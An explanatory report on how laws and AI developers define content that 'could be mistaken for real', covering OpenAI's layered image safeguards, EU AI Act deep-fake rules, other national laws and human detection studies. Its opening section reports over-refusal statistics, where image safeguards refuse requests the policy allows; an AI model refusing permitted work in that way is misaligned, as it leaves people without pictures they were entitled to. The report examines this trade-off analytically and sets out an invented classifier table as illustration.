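# "Could be mistaken for real" as a rule for generative models: definitions, evidence, training and testing

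## What the rule is for and what it must sort

Generative models are AI systems that produce images, video, audio or text on request. Some of their output is hard to tell from a photograph, a recording or a document that a person wrote, and lawmakers, online platforms and AI developers have made rules for such content. The wording varies a good deal, but the rules share some version of the criterion "could be mistaken for real". Any rule that depends on whether content meets that criterion is a realism test. Such a rule may require the model to refuse to make the content, or require the publisher to label it.

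Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires labels on "deep fakes" (roughly, AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing subjects and would falsely appear authentic or truthful). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take about fifty pages to explain how to apply this and three related duties. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). That is too many for any staff to review, so automated checks have to do most of the sorting.

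### From request to picture

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of the local mayor accepting an envelope of cash. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which accompanied an image generator built into the chatbot's model, describes three points where the system can stop the request. The chat model can decline to start the image generator, as its safety training taught it to do for some requests. If it goes ahead, classifiers check the prompt and can block generation. Once a picture exists, more classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies check it and can withhold it from the user.

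OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the same outline, but a single safety model now checks the input text and images as well as the output image. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* extends the checks to output frames and audio transcripts.

These stages use different evidence. The words "the mayor taking cash" leave open whether the user wants a photograph or a cartoon, so checking the prompt often involves guessing. The output check can assess how much the finished picture looks like a photograph. No stage has access to the caption the user will add later or the website where the picture will appear, and both affect whether anyone is fooled. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

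Adding a safety stage also adds over-refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the policy allows. For the GPT-4o generator, OpenAI turned thousands of conversations with red teamers (people it had asked to attack the system) into an automated test. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and over-refusal 94.1% of the time. Switching on the chat model's own refusals raised the first figure by 1.6 points, to 97.1%, and lowered the second by 8.5 points, to 85.6%. On prompts meant to reflect everyday use, the extra refusals changed each figure by only 0.3 points, probably because few everyday prompts come near the limit of what the policy allows.

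A prompt designed to produce a forbidden image can also result in a harmless one, instead of being blocked or fulfilled. When OpenAI ran such prompts through the larger Images 2.5 model, 77.0% ended in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended with a forbidden picture on the screen. Those prompts were deliberately hostile, so the 1.09% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get forbidden images.

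### Where the rule is written down

A realism test can be part of a model specification, a usage policy or a safety classifier, and it serves a different purpose in each.

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI describes its own as "an interface, not an implementation". The company trains and evaluates models against the specification, which sets out the wanted behaviour but not the training method. The specification separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can change by asking. A usage policy covers what people may do with the product. Someone who asks for an innocuous picture and then posts it as news may break the usage policy even though the model followed its specification.

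A safety classifier is a model that sorts prompts or outputs into allowed and disallowed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy itself. Staff label thousands of examples under the policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from the labels. Newer reasoning classifiers take the policy text as input alongside the content and work out how it applies. A vague word such as "realistic" therefore causes trouble during labelling for a traditional classifier, which learns the labellers' interpretation, and on every item for a reasoning classifier, which has to interpret the word afresh each time. Even so, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its reasoning models.

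### Four consequences, four thresholds

At least four responses are in use for content that meets the test: refusing to make it, requiring the consent of the person shown, adding a visible label, or telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Each needs a threshold for how likely a mistake has to be, and on whose part, before the response applies. There is no good reason to expect one threshold to suit all four.

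Refusal is the bluntest response because the user gets nothing, and no later step can recover a legitimate picture that was wrongly refused. That is a reason to set a high bar for refusing, and OpenAI reasoned roughly this way when it loosened its image rules in 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's head of model behaviour described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm. But the bar also depends on how bad the harm is. For uploaded photographs that might show a child, OpenAI instead tuned its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children.

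A consent requirement protects the person whose likeness (recognisable face, body or voice) appears in the content, whether or not any viewer is deceived. A caricature that fools nobody can still use someone's face. So the natural threshold for consent is recognisability, and a realism test is at best a rough substitute for it. Consent requirements can also be weaker or stronger. For example, when OpenAI launched the GPT-4o generator, it allowed pictures of adult public figures by default and let any public figure opt out.

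A label lets the content through, so a mistaken label usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal, and a lower threshold for labeling seems reasonable. But a mistaken label still does some harm. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* reports that users objected when Meta put its labels on pictures with small edits, such as an expanded background. Meta then softened the wording to "AI Info".

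How much a label achieves depends on what it is for. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) compared labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn of possible harm, and found that both lowered belief in the posts. Labels seem less effective against persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested arguments about public policy and found the result stated in its title. An argument can persuade regardless of who wrote it, whereas a fake photograph works mainly by passing for evidence, so the result probably doesn't fully apply to pictures. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a label can always replace refusal when the stakes are high.

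The duty to disclose that someone is talking to an AI applies even when no picture is involved. Disclosure takes little effort, since the European Commission considers one clear notice at the start usually enough. The threshold for requiring it can therefore be very low, and the Commission excuses providers only where "almost no doubt" remains for an average member of the expected audience. The imagined viewer depends on the consequence, even within this one article of the law. For deep fakes, the Commission does not use the average person. If the publisher can reasonably expect children or elderly people to see the content, it may be enough that the content would deceive them.

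(The AI Act also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on generated content. That duty has exceptions, for standard editing among other things, but it applies to a dragon as much as to a politician, so it isn't a realism test.)

### What "real" can mean

The everyday phrase runs together four properties.

Something is photorealistic if it looks as if a camera had recorded it, whether or not the scene is believable. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can be photorealistic but not believable, even if someone passes it off as a tourist's snapshot. The European Commission lists an AI-generated image of such a sphinx among its examples of what is not a deep fake, and says that photorealism alone doesn't make something a deep fake.

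Content is plausible if it shows something that exists or could exist. A typed transcript of a council meeting that never happened, with a forged clerk's signature, is plausible because councils do hold meetings like that. It is plausible even though it looks nothing like a photograph, the clerk had no part in it and its contents are false.

Content is authentic if it came from the source it claims and was made the way it claims. A child's crayon drawing of a dragon, presented as a child's crayon drawing, is authentic even though it doesn't look like a photograph, shows something implausible and doesn't record any fact.

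Truth is factual correctness. It is not fully separate from plausibility, since anything that did happen could happen, so a true item is always plausible in the sense just given. But an item can be true without being photorealistic or authentic. For example, a forged memo that reports the correct election result is true but not authentic.

The European Commission makes the same distinction between authenticity and truthfulness. Because the legal definition joins them with "or", content need only falsely appear to be one or the other. If a developer's rule uses only the word "realistic", readers have to work out which of the four properties it refers to. Which property is meant matters most for text and documents, because photorealism barely applies to them.

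### Seven cases

This report refers to the following items by letter. In A, B and F, the mayor is a real, identifiable person in office who has never taken a bribe.

- (A) A photorealistic image of the mayor taking cash. It is plausible, inauthentic and false, and it bears on a real person's reputation.
- (B) The same scene as a cartoon. The accusation and the likeness remain, but nobody will take the drawing for a photograph.
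- (C) A photorealistic flood in an invented street. The picture shows no real person or place, though floods like it happen, and a viewer could suppose that this one did.
- (D) A news photograph from which an AI tool has removed the noise, meaning the grainy speckle of a shot in poor light. A photographer took it, the event occurred, and software has nevertheless altered a large share of the pixels.
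- (E) A receipt for a restaurant meal that nobody ate. It could be a prop for a play or an attachment to a false expense claim, and the file would be identical.
- (F) A satirical news article about the mayor. It borrows the form of a news report, and whether readers get the joke depends heavily on where they meet it.
- (G) A cloned voice reading a novel. The words are fiction and make no claim about the world, but listeners may believe that the voice's owner sat in a studio and read them.

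A case can call for one of the four consequences without calling for the others. Someone could want consent for G without wanting it refused, or want a label on C even though there is nobody to ask for consent. Disclosure that listeners are talking to an AI would apply to G only if the voice also answered them.

### Counting the mistakes

Most classifiers produce a confidence score, and the developer picks the cut-off above which the system blocks an item. This cut-off is also called a threshold, but it is separate from the threshold in the rule, which defines what counts as a violation. Recall is the share of violating items that the system blocks. Precision is the share of blocked items that were violations.

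The counts below are invented. They describe one classifier on 1,000 images, of which 100 break the rule, at two cut-offs.

| | Block at 0.3 or above | Block at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Violating, blocked | 95 | 70 |
| Violating, let through | 5 | 30 |
| Allowed, blocked | 105 | 10 |
| Allowed, let through | 795 | 890 |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| Precision | 47.5% | 87.5% |

Lowering the cut-off catches 25 more violations but blocks 95 more legitimate images. Whether that is better depends on what "block" means. The lower cut-off (left-hand column) may be fine if it means adding a small label, but if it means refusal, 105 people are denied a picture they were entitled to.

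OpenAI's classifier for photorealistic children in uploads favors recall over precision. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, 1,113 of which showed photorealistic children, it had 97% recall and 80% precision. Those rates imply that it also flagged about 270 images that showed no photorealistic child. Using two classifiers in sequence can reduce the trade-off. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier with high recall to pick out potentially relevant content, then a slower reasoning model to review it.

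Precision also depends on how common violations are, so test figures are easy to misread. At the stricter cut-off in the table, precision is 87.5% on a test set where one image in ten breaks the rule. If only one in 1,000 did, the classifier would block 700 violations and about 11,100 legitimate images out of every million images, and precision would fall to about 6%. At 4 billion images a week, it would wrongly block about 44 million.

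These calculations assume that we know which 100 images break the rule. Suppose a second panel of informed people applies the same rule and decides that 20 of the 100 were acceptable, including 5 that the classifier had blocked at the 0.7 cut-off. With the same classifier and cut-off, recall rises from 70% to 81% and precision falls from 87.5% to 81%.

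## How laws define content that looks real

Two panels applying the same rule can disagree about an image if the rule leaves part of its meaning open. A law with a realism test needs to specify at least what the content must resemble, how closely it must do so, whose perception counts, and whether the maker's intentions matter. Few laws in force specify all four.

Under Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act, a deep fake must resemble something "existing", which can be persons, objects, places, entities or events. It must also be content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be or what kind of person the content must mislead, and it doesn't mention intent. The European Commission tried to fill these gaps in its guidelines of 20 July 2026.

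The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

"Deployers" must label deep fakes. These are people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes picture A, the mayor taking cash, purely to amuse friends does not have to label it, however convincing it is. An advertising agency or newspaper that made the same picture would have to label it. A platform that only carries other people's pictures is not a deployer.

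### The EU definition, criterion by criterion

The Commission splits the definition into four criteria, and content has to meet all of them.

The content must first resemble its subject. Under Recital 134, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the resemblance should be "appreciable", which the Commission takes to mean highly similar but not necessarily identical. The deployer should compare the content objectively with the subject and consider how far it reproduces the subject's distinctive features. This comparison is easy to imagine for a politician's face or a famous building.

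The Commission interprets "existing" to include many subjects that don't exist. A subject qualifies if it exists or if it "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". The Commission bases this on the purpose of the labelling duty, which is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. Invented people and events can deceive viewers too, so a definition limited to real ones would miss much of the problem. The Commission excludes only unrealistic subjects with no potential to mislead, such as dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without mechanical aids.

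A picture of an invented street has no original, so it can only be compared with streets in general, and any competent picture of a street meets the resemblance criterion. For invented subjects, the criterion therefore excludes very little, and whether the definition covers the content depends mostly on whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The list of subjects doesn't exclude much either. "Objects" takes in buildings, artworks and consumer goods. "Entities", which many readers would take to mean organisations, here means animals and other non-human living things. "Events" means realistic scenes or situations, and "persons" includes synthetic avatars and personal characteristics such as a voice. The medium is a firmer limit. The definition doesn't cover text, so the satirical news article F can't be a deep fake as long as it is only text. (Article 50(4) has a separate labelling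 duty for some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but that duty doesn't depend on whether anyone could mistake the text for something else.)

For the remaining criterion, false appearance, the Commission wants deployers to assess the content as a whole, including its message, the setting in which people will encounter it, and what the foreseeable audience expects. Audiences don't expect the scenery in a feature film to be authentic, so AI-generated backgrounds and special effects usually fall outside the definition. The Commission considers a fully AI-generated actor, or a real actor made to look younger with software, likely to fall within it. Small technical edits such as noise removal usually don't.

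The Commission considers a highly photorealistic image more likely to be a deep fake because it probably resembles something that exists. But not every photorealistic image is a deep fake. The flying sphinx isn't, and neither is a computer-generated prairie behind a real actor, which can look like a photograph without misleading anyone. A deep fake also doesn't have to be photorealistic. The Commission's examples include audio in which cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discuss the news.

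The Commission calls the assessment objective, so content can be a "deep fake" even if the deployer didn't mean to deceive anyone. Another of its examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. Presumably the chief executive approved it and nobody meant any harm, but employees could still believe that their boss had recorded the message. The wording of Article 3(60) supports the Commission's reading, since it describes how content would appear, not what anyone intended. Ignoring intent also makes practical sense, because viewers make the same mistake whatever the publisher had in mind, and an authority that had to prove intent before requiring a label would often be too late for the label to help. The drawback is that honest publishers have the same duty as dishonest ones, often without suspecting that they have made a deep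 fake.

### The mayor and the flood

Suppose a campaign group publishes picture A, which meets every criterion. It shows a real, recognisable mayor in a believable event. Viewers could wrongly conclude that the picture is a photograph and that the bribe happened. If the picture were part of an evidently satirical programme, the group could use a less intrusive label, but it would still have to disclose that AI made the picture.

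The cartoon version, B, is probably not a deep fake. It shows the same mayor and the same event, so it arguably meets every part of the definition except false appearance. Nobody will think that a camera recorded it, but the definition also covers content that falsely appears truthful, and a viewer could still come away believing that the mayor takes bribes. The Commission lists a cartoon among its examples of what is not a deep fake, but that cartoon depicts a historical event, which presumably happened, so the example doesn't settle how to classify a drawing that makes a false accusation. Readers take a cartoon on a newspaper's opinion page as comment, so it seems a stretch to say that it "appears truthful". A cartoon in a news bulletin, presented as a reconstruction of how the mayor took the money, is much harder to classify, and the definition would cover it if read literally.

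C, the photorealistic flood in an invented street, would arguably fall outside the definition if "existing" meant "actually existing", since neither the street nor the flood exists. Under the Commission's reading of "existing", C meets that criterion, and whether it is a deep fake then depends on context. It is a deep fake if a local news site posts it on a wet evening as a picture of that night's flooding, but not if it is used as scenery in a video game or film.

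An advertisement for flood insurance that shows an AI-generated flood is a borderline case. The Commission accepts an AI-generated background behind a real product as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the product. An insurer could argue that the flood is only background, but a critic could answer that the advertisement relies entirely on the flood to sell the insurance.

### Two observers in one article

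Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, people must be told that a chatbot is an AI unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard draws on EU consumer law, which has long used the idea of an average consumer.

The Commission wants providers to apply the test in two steps. They first identify the people likely to use the system, including people outside the target market who could foreseeably come across it. Then they ask how informed and careful an average member of that audience is. A coding assistant available only to professional developers probably doesn't need a notice, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website does.

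For deep fakes, the Commission uses a different observer, the more easily misled part of the foreseeable audience. The Act permits this because Article 3(60) refers only to "a person", without the three adjectives.

The choice of observer can greatly affect whether a video needs a label. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people see a video, and 2,000 of them have little experience of AI. The video fools 40% of the inexperienced viewers (800 people) and 5% of the rest (400 people), which is 12% of the whole audience. A test based on the average viewer would let the video go unlabelled, because that viewer isn't fooled, even though inexperienced viewers are a fifth of the audience and two thirds of the people fooled.

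The main argument for the deep-fake observer is that fraud harms the people who fall for it, even if most others would have noticed. Labelling is also a fairly small burden on publishers. But in any large audience somebody will believe almost anything, so a test based on the most credulous viewer would put labels on nearly everything, and people might then stop reading them. The Commission warns of such "banner blindness" in discussing chatbot notices. It sets no minimum for how large the misled part of the audience must be, or for how many of its members the content must fool.

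One limit on the deep-fake observer's role is the foreseeable audience. A company that shows a video only in its corporate newsletter doesn't have to plan for a leak. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that this limit helps much less with content designed for sharing, because its foreseeable audience is far wider. The firm advises businesses to document the audience and channels they had in mind.

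The other limit is that the subject must be realistic. A five-year-old may well believe in a convincing video of a dragon, but the Commission puts dragons outside the definition without asking what a five-year-old would think. (Strictly speaking, the exclusion also requires that the content have no potential to mislead, which could let the five-year-old back in. Since the Commission names dragons without any such qualification, it probably doesn't intend this.)

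The average-person test is easier to predict because it builds on established consumer law, and it prevents a few unusually trusting users from dictating how every product works. But it doesn't protect the minority who really are confused. The Commission seems uncomfortable with that, because it restores much of the protection. It expects less care from an audience that is likely to include children or elderly people. And a provider can't use the exception if its system is open to a public that includes vulnerable people for whom the system's nature is less obvious.

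So for products open to everyone, the two observers are more alike than their descriptions suggest. The default may be a bigger difference. A chatbot needs a notice unless its provider can show that it is obviously an AI, whereas a video needs a label only if it would deceive someone.

A customer-service agent that speaks in a cloned voice can face both tests, because it interacts with people and may also generate deep fakes. Reed Smith notes that the Commission hasn't fully explained whether one disclosure can cover both duties.

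### Laws outside the EU

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, which can carry a prison sentence, to knowingly publish certain "digital forgeries" online. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable individual, made or altered by technological means. The Act's test is stricter than "resembles". A reasonable person who views the image as a whole must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

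If the person shown is an adult, the offence also requires that they didn't consent to publication, that they hadn't voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image isn't a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. If the person is a minor, the publisher must have had one of several listed intentions, such as humiliating or harassing the minor. The President signed the Act on 19 May 2025, according to *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, a page from the US child-protection organisation NCMEC. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the criminal provisions took effect immediately.

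The same Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown. The terms "digital forgery" and "indistinguishable" don't appear in that part, so on its face the text doesn't require a victim who wants an image taken down to show that a reasonable person would believe it was real.

US federal law used "indistinguishable" long before generative AI. A 1996 statute on child sexual abuse images covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down that wording as too broad under the First Amendment. Congress responded in 2003 with narrower wording, now in section 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code, which covers computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from those of a minor. The statute defines the word as "virtually indistinguishable", meaning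 that an ordinary person would conclude that the image shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Unlike the 2025 Act, this wording doesn't require an identifiable individual.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Under its test, the operator must give a clear notice only if a reasonable person would be "misled to believe" that they are interacting with a human. The EU instead requires a notice by default, with an exception for chatbots whose nature is obvious. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*.

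Under California's SB 243, an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to an AI, whether or not anyone would be misled, and must repeat the reminder at least every three hours in continuing conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a successor bill on 10 September 2026, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps the reasonable-person test but replaces the duties towards known minors with broader ones, including periodic notices in language suited to a child.

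The new duties start on 1 July 2027. California bills usually take effect on 1 January, so there could be a six-month gap between the old protections and the new ones. Separating adults from children is still an attractive solution to the problem of the observer, because nobody has to work out what a mixed audience would believe. Adults get a reasonable-person test, and children get a notice in every case.

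South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a clear notice or label on images, audio and video that are "difficult to distinguish from reality". The legislature enacted the law on 21 January 2025, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), and it took effect a year later. Businesses must consider their main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances when they design the notice, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Users' vulnerability therefore affects how the notice looks, but not whether the law requires one.

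Korea's realism test also has a narrower role than the EU's. All output from generative AI services needs some kind of label, but for ordinary output a machine-readable mark can be enough if the user also gets at least one text or voice message. If the output is hard to tell from reality, people must be able to perceive the label itself. The duty falls on businesses that provide AI systems or services, so a YouTuber who makes a realistic video with OpenAI's Sora has no duty under the Act, though a professional YouTuber might well have one in the EU. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that Korea is combining the rules with a transition period.

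India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* reproduces the definition of "synthetically generated information", which sets two conditions. The content must appear "real, authentic or true", and it must portray an individual or event in a way that is, or that people are likely to perceive as, indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event. A flood is an event, so C could qualify. A receipt for a meal that nobody ate (E) may not, because it is neither a person nor obviously an event, although the EU's term "objects" would cover an image of a receipt.

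The Indian definition doesn't mention intent, but it excludes some good-faith uses. According to ThePrint, the IT ministry has explained that these include preparing training materials and reducing a file's size. The amendments took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*.

China's deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, are the oldest of the recent labelling rules. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label when certain services may confuse the public or lead them to mistake the content for something else. These services include face swapping, voice imitation, realistic virtual scenes and text generation that simulates a human writer. The provisions therefore apply a realism test to text, which the EU's deep-fake definition leaves out.

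| Law | What the content must resemble | How closely | In whose eyes | Does intent matter? | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, deep fakes (Articles 3(60) and 50(4)) | People, objects, places, animals or events that exist or plausibly could | Appreciably, with a false appearance of authenticity or truth | A person; an easily misled part of the foreseeable audience may suffice | No | 2 August 2026 |
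| EU, chatbots (Article 50(1)) | Not specified; a notice is the default | Exempt only if the AI is obvious | Average, reasonably careful member of the audience | No | 2 August 2026 |
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act (crime) | An authentic intimate image of an identifiable individual | Indistinguishable | Reasonable person | Adults: intent to harm, or actual harm. Minors: listed intentions | 19 May 2025 |
| US, 18 U.S.C. 2256 | An image of an actual minor | Virtually indistinguishable | Ordinary person | Not in the definition | 2003 |
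| California, SB 243 | A human conversation partner | Enough to mislead | Reasonable person | No | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "Reality" | Difficult to distinguish | Not specified | No | 22 January 2026 |
| India, IT Rules | A natural person or real-world event | Indistinguishable, or likely to seem so | Not specified | Only through good-faith exclusions | 20 February 2026 |
| China, deep synthesis provisions | Human writing, voices, faces or real scenes, among others | Enough to confuse or mislead | The public | No | 10 January 2023 |

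The column on closeness mixes two kinds of test. "Indistinguishable" and "difficult to distinguish" compare the content with authentic material, while "misled" and "falsely appear" concern what someone would believe in a particular setting. For example, a caption that identifies a picture as AI-generated leaves the picture itself looking just as much like a photograph, but people who read the caption are no longer misled. A classifier that sees only the finished picture has a reasonable chance of applying a comparison test, but it lacks the information about the setting that a belief test also requires.

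### Is the EU reading too broad?

According to Reed Smith, many in the technology industry had hoped that the Commission would narrow its draft, but it didn't. The draft of May 2026 covered content resembling "someone or something that can exist or could have existed in reality". The law firm Covington (2026) concluded that content could be a deep fake without resembling any recognisable real person, thing or event. The final guidelines add the word "plausibly". Compared with the draft wording that Covington quotes, this looks more like a slight narrowing, or no change, than an expansion, although *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), a summary from the industry association European Outdoor Group, presents plausible subjects as an expansion of the draft's scope.

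The Commission's position faces a serious textual objection. The legislators wrote "existing". If that includes anything that could plausibly exist, the word excludes little beyond fantastical things such as dragons, and "realistic" would have been a clearer choice. The best reply is that content can resemble a kind of thing as well as a particular thing. A picture of an invented street, for example, resembles existing streets. This reading is defensible, but the requirement of "appreciable" resemblance would then exclude very little. The Court of Justice could reasonably decide either way.

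Reed Smith is mainly concerned that the legal meaning of "deep fake" differs from the everyday one. Most people associate deep fakes with impersonation and bad intent. A company that sells synthetic voices with the speakers' full consent may not realise that the term could cover its product. That is a compliance problem, but the objection is mostly to the name. Reed Smith also says that the label doesn't mean that content is harmful or unlawful.

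A more substantive worry is that labels could become so common that they do little to help viewers spot the pictures that could seriously mislead them. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include an AI-generated product image that makes the product look more appealing than it is, so a large share of advertising could end up with labels. The duty has applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how bad this will be.

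The Commission's reason for the broad reading, however, is that plausible inventions can be a major source of deception. That seems right for C. A fake picture of a flood can frighten people or raise money for victims who don't exist, and it may even be harder to debunk if nobody can go and look at the street. A definition limited to real subjects would also be easy to evade, because a deceiver could invent the place.

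Like the EU's rules, India's and South Korea's labelling rules don't require an identifiable real subject. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does, but violators face up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and up to three when the victim is a minor. A narrower definition makes sense when the consequence is prison rather than a label.

A definition this broad is defensible for labelling, but it leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Almost anything realistic meets the resemblance and existence criteria, so the outcome usually depends on context and audience, which deployers have to judge case by case with large fines at stake. The definition would be a poor basis for refusals, because a cautious model would refuse both the hoaxer and the game designer who wants a flooded street.

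## How often people take generated content for real

Whether viewers would take a picture for real is partly a factual question, and researchers have tested it many times. In a typical experiment, participants see or hear real and generated items one at a time and judge whether each is real or generated. The main result is the percentage of correct answers, which is easy to misread because it combines how well people can tell real items from generated ones with how readily they answer "AI".

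### Separating ability from suspicion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It uses the hit rate, here the share of generated items that participants call AI, and the false-alarm rate, the share of real items that they also call AI. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell real and generated content apart. For people with no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a d′ of 2 to about 84%.

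Suppose people get 54% right and have no bias toward either answer. Then they call 54% of the generated items AI, but also 46% of the real ones. Since z(54%) is 0.10 and z(46%) is −0.10, the difference between them, d′, is 0.2, which means people can barely tell generated items from real ones.

The criterion measures bias and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is positive for people who lean towards "real" and negative for people who lean towards "AI". For example, a trusting viewer might call 50% of generated items and 31% of real items AI, while a suspicious viewer calls 69% of generated items and 50% of real items AI. Both have a d′ of 0.5, and both get about 60% right on an even mix. But the trusting viewer takes 50% of generated items for real, and the suspicious viewer only 31%. If nine items in ten are real, the trusting viewer gets 67% right and the suspicious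 viewer 52%, although each still has a d′ of 0.5.

### Images

In the web experiment reported in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people completed 233 sessions of 20 portraits each. Pavão gave descriptions of real photographs to the image generator Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Participants correctly classified 54% of the portraits overall (55.8% of the photographs and 51.8% of the generated portraits).

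In Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 participants did much better on similar material. They judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, mixed with real photographs, and averaged 85.2% correct. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) splits the same data into 85.7% on photographs and 84.7% on generated portraits, which gives a d′ of about 2.1, ten times Pavão's. The generators differ, but Pavão's hand-picking probably explains much of the gap. Pavão discarded portraits that looked artificial or stylised, while Kim and Kim's participants most often cited a painting-like look and odd textures.

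For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as photographs of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, six image generators made pictures from the descriptions, and the researchers used the pictures without hand-picking them. The 136 participants, none of whom had forensic training, were right 64.8% of the time. Detection ranged from 93.0% for pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

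Tan and colleagues' participants did slightly better than chance when they flagged 48.5% of the Gemini images as synthetic, although the paper describes that result as indistinguishable from chance. They also called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic, so someone equally suspicious but unable to tell the two apart would have flagged about 35.8% of the Gemini images, not 50%. Flagging 48.5% gives a d′ of about 0.3, which is poor but above zero.

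The largest of these experiments is also the oldest, with data from August 2024. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 players of Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz, which mixed easy and hard images, and found that 62% were correct. Of more than 1,000 images, only three fooled over 80% of the players who saw them, and all three were real photographs. The one most often misjudged, which 87% got wrong, shows US troops in Afghanistan, with odd light and a helicopter's rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter.

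### Video, voice and text

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 US adults silent video clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly and showed no bias towards answering "real" or "AI". *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared generation methods with 87 viewers, who identified 79% of the clips generated from a still image as AI, but only 43% of those Veo 3 generated from text alone. They also called 36% of the real footage AI, so d′ for the text-to-video clips is only about 0.2.

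*DF26* (2026) tested more recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, on five-second muted clips of people speaking in public settings. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, and 24.0% of the real ones. They could therefore tell the difference to some extent (d′ is about 0.8), though they leaned strongly towards answering "real", so the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result. The same volunteers did better on fakes from two older collections, with d′ of 1.3 and 1.1. Because the people and the procedure were the same, this is fairly convincing evidence that newer fake video is harder to tell from real footage.

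A voice study shows how results can mislead without signal detection analysis. Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game, covering 138 speech systems, and compared them with results from a 2021 version of the game in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis but have become more suspicious of all speech.

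That is only half right, I think it's fair to say, if one works through the numbers.

If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have flagged more of both the real and fake recordings, including about 80% of the fakes. They flagged 71.2% of the fakes, so they had also become worse at telling real from fake, with d′ falling from about 1.2 to 0.9. Different recordings may explain some of the change, since the newer game used many more speech systems and at least some new real speech. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to catch, and listeners flagged 61.3% of them.

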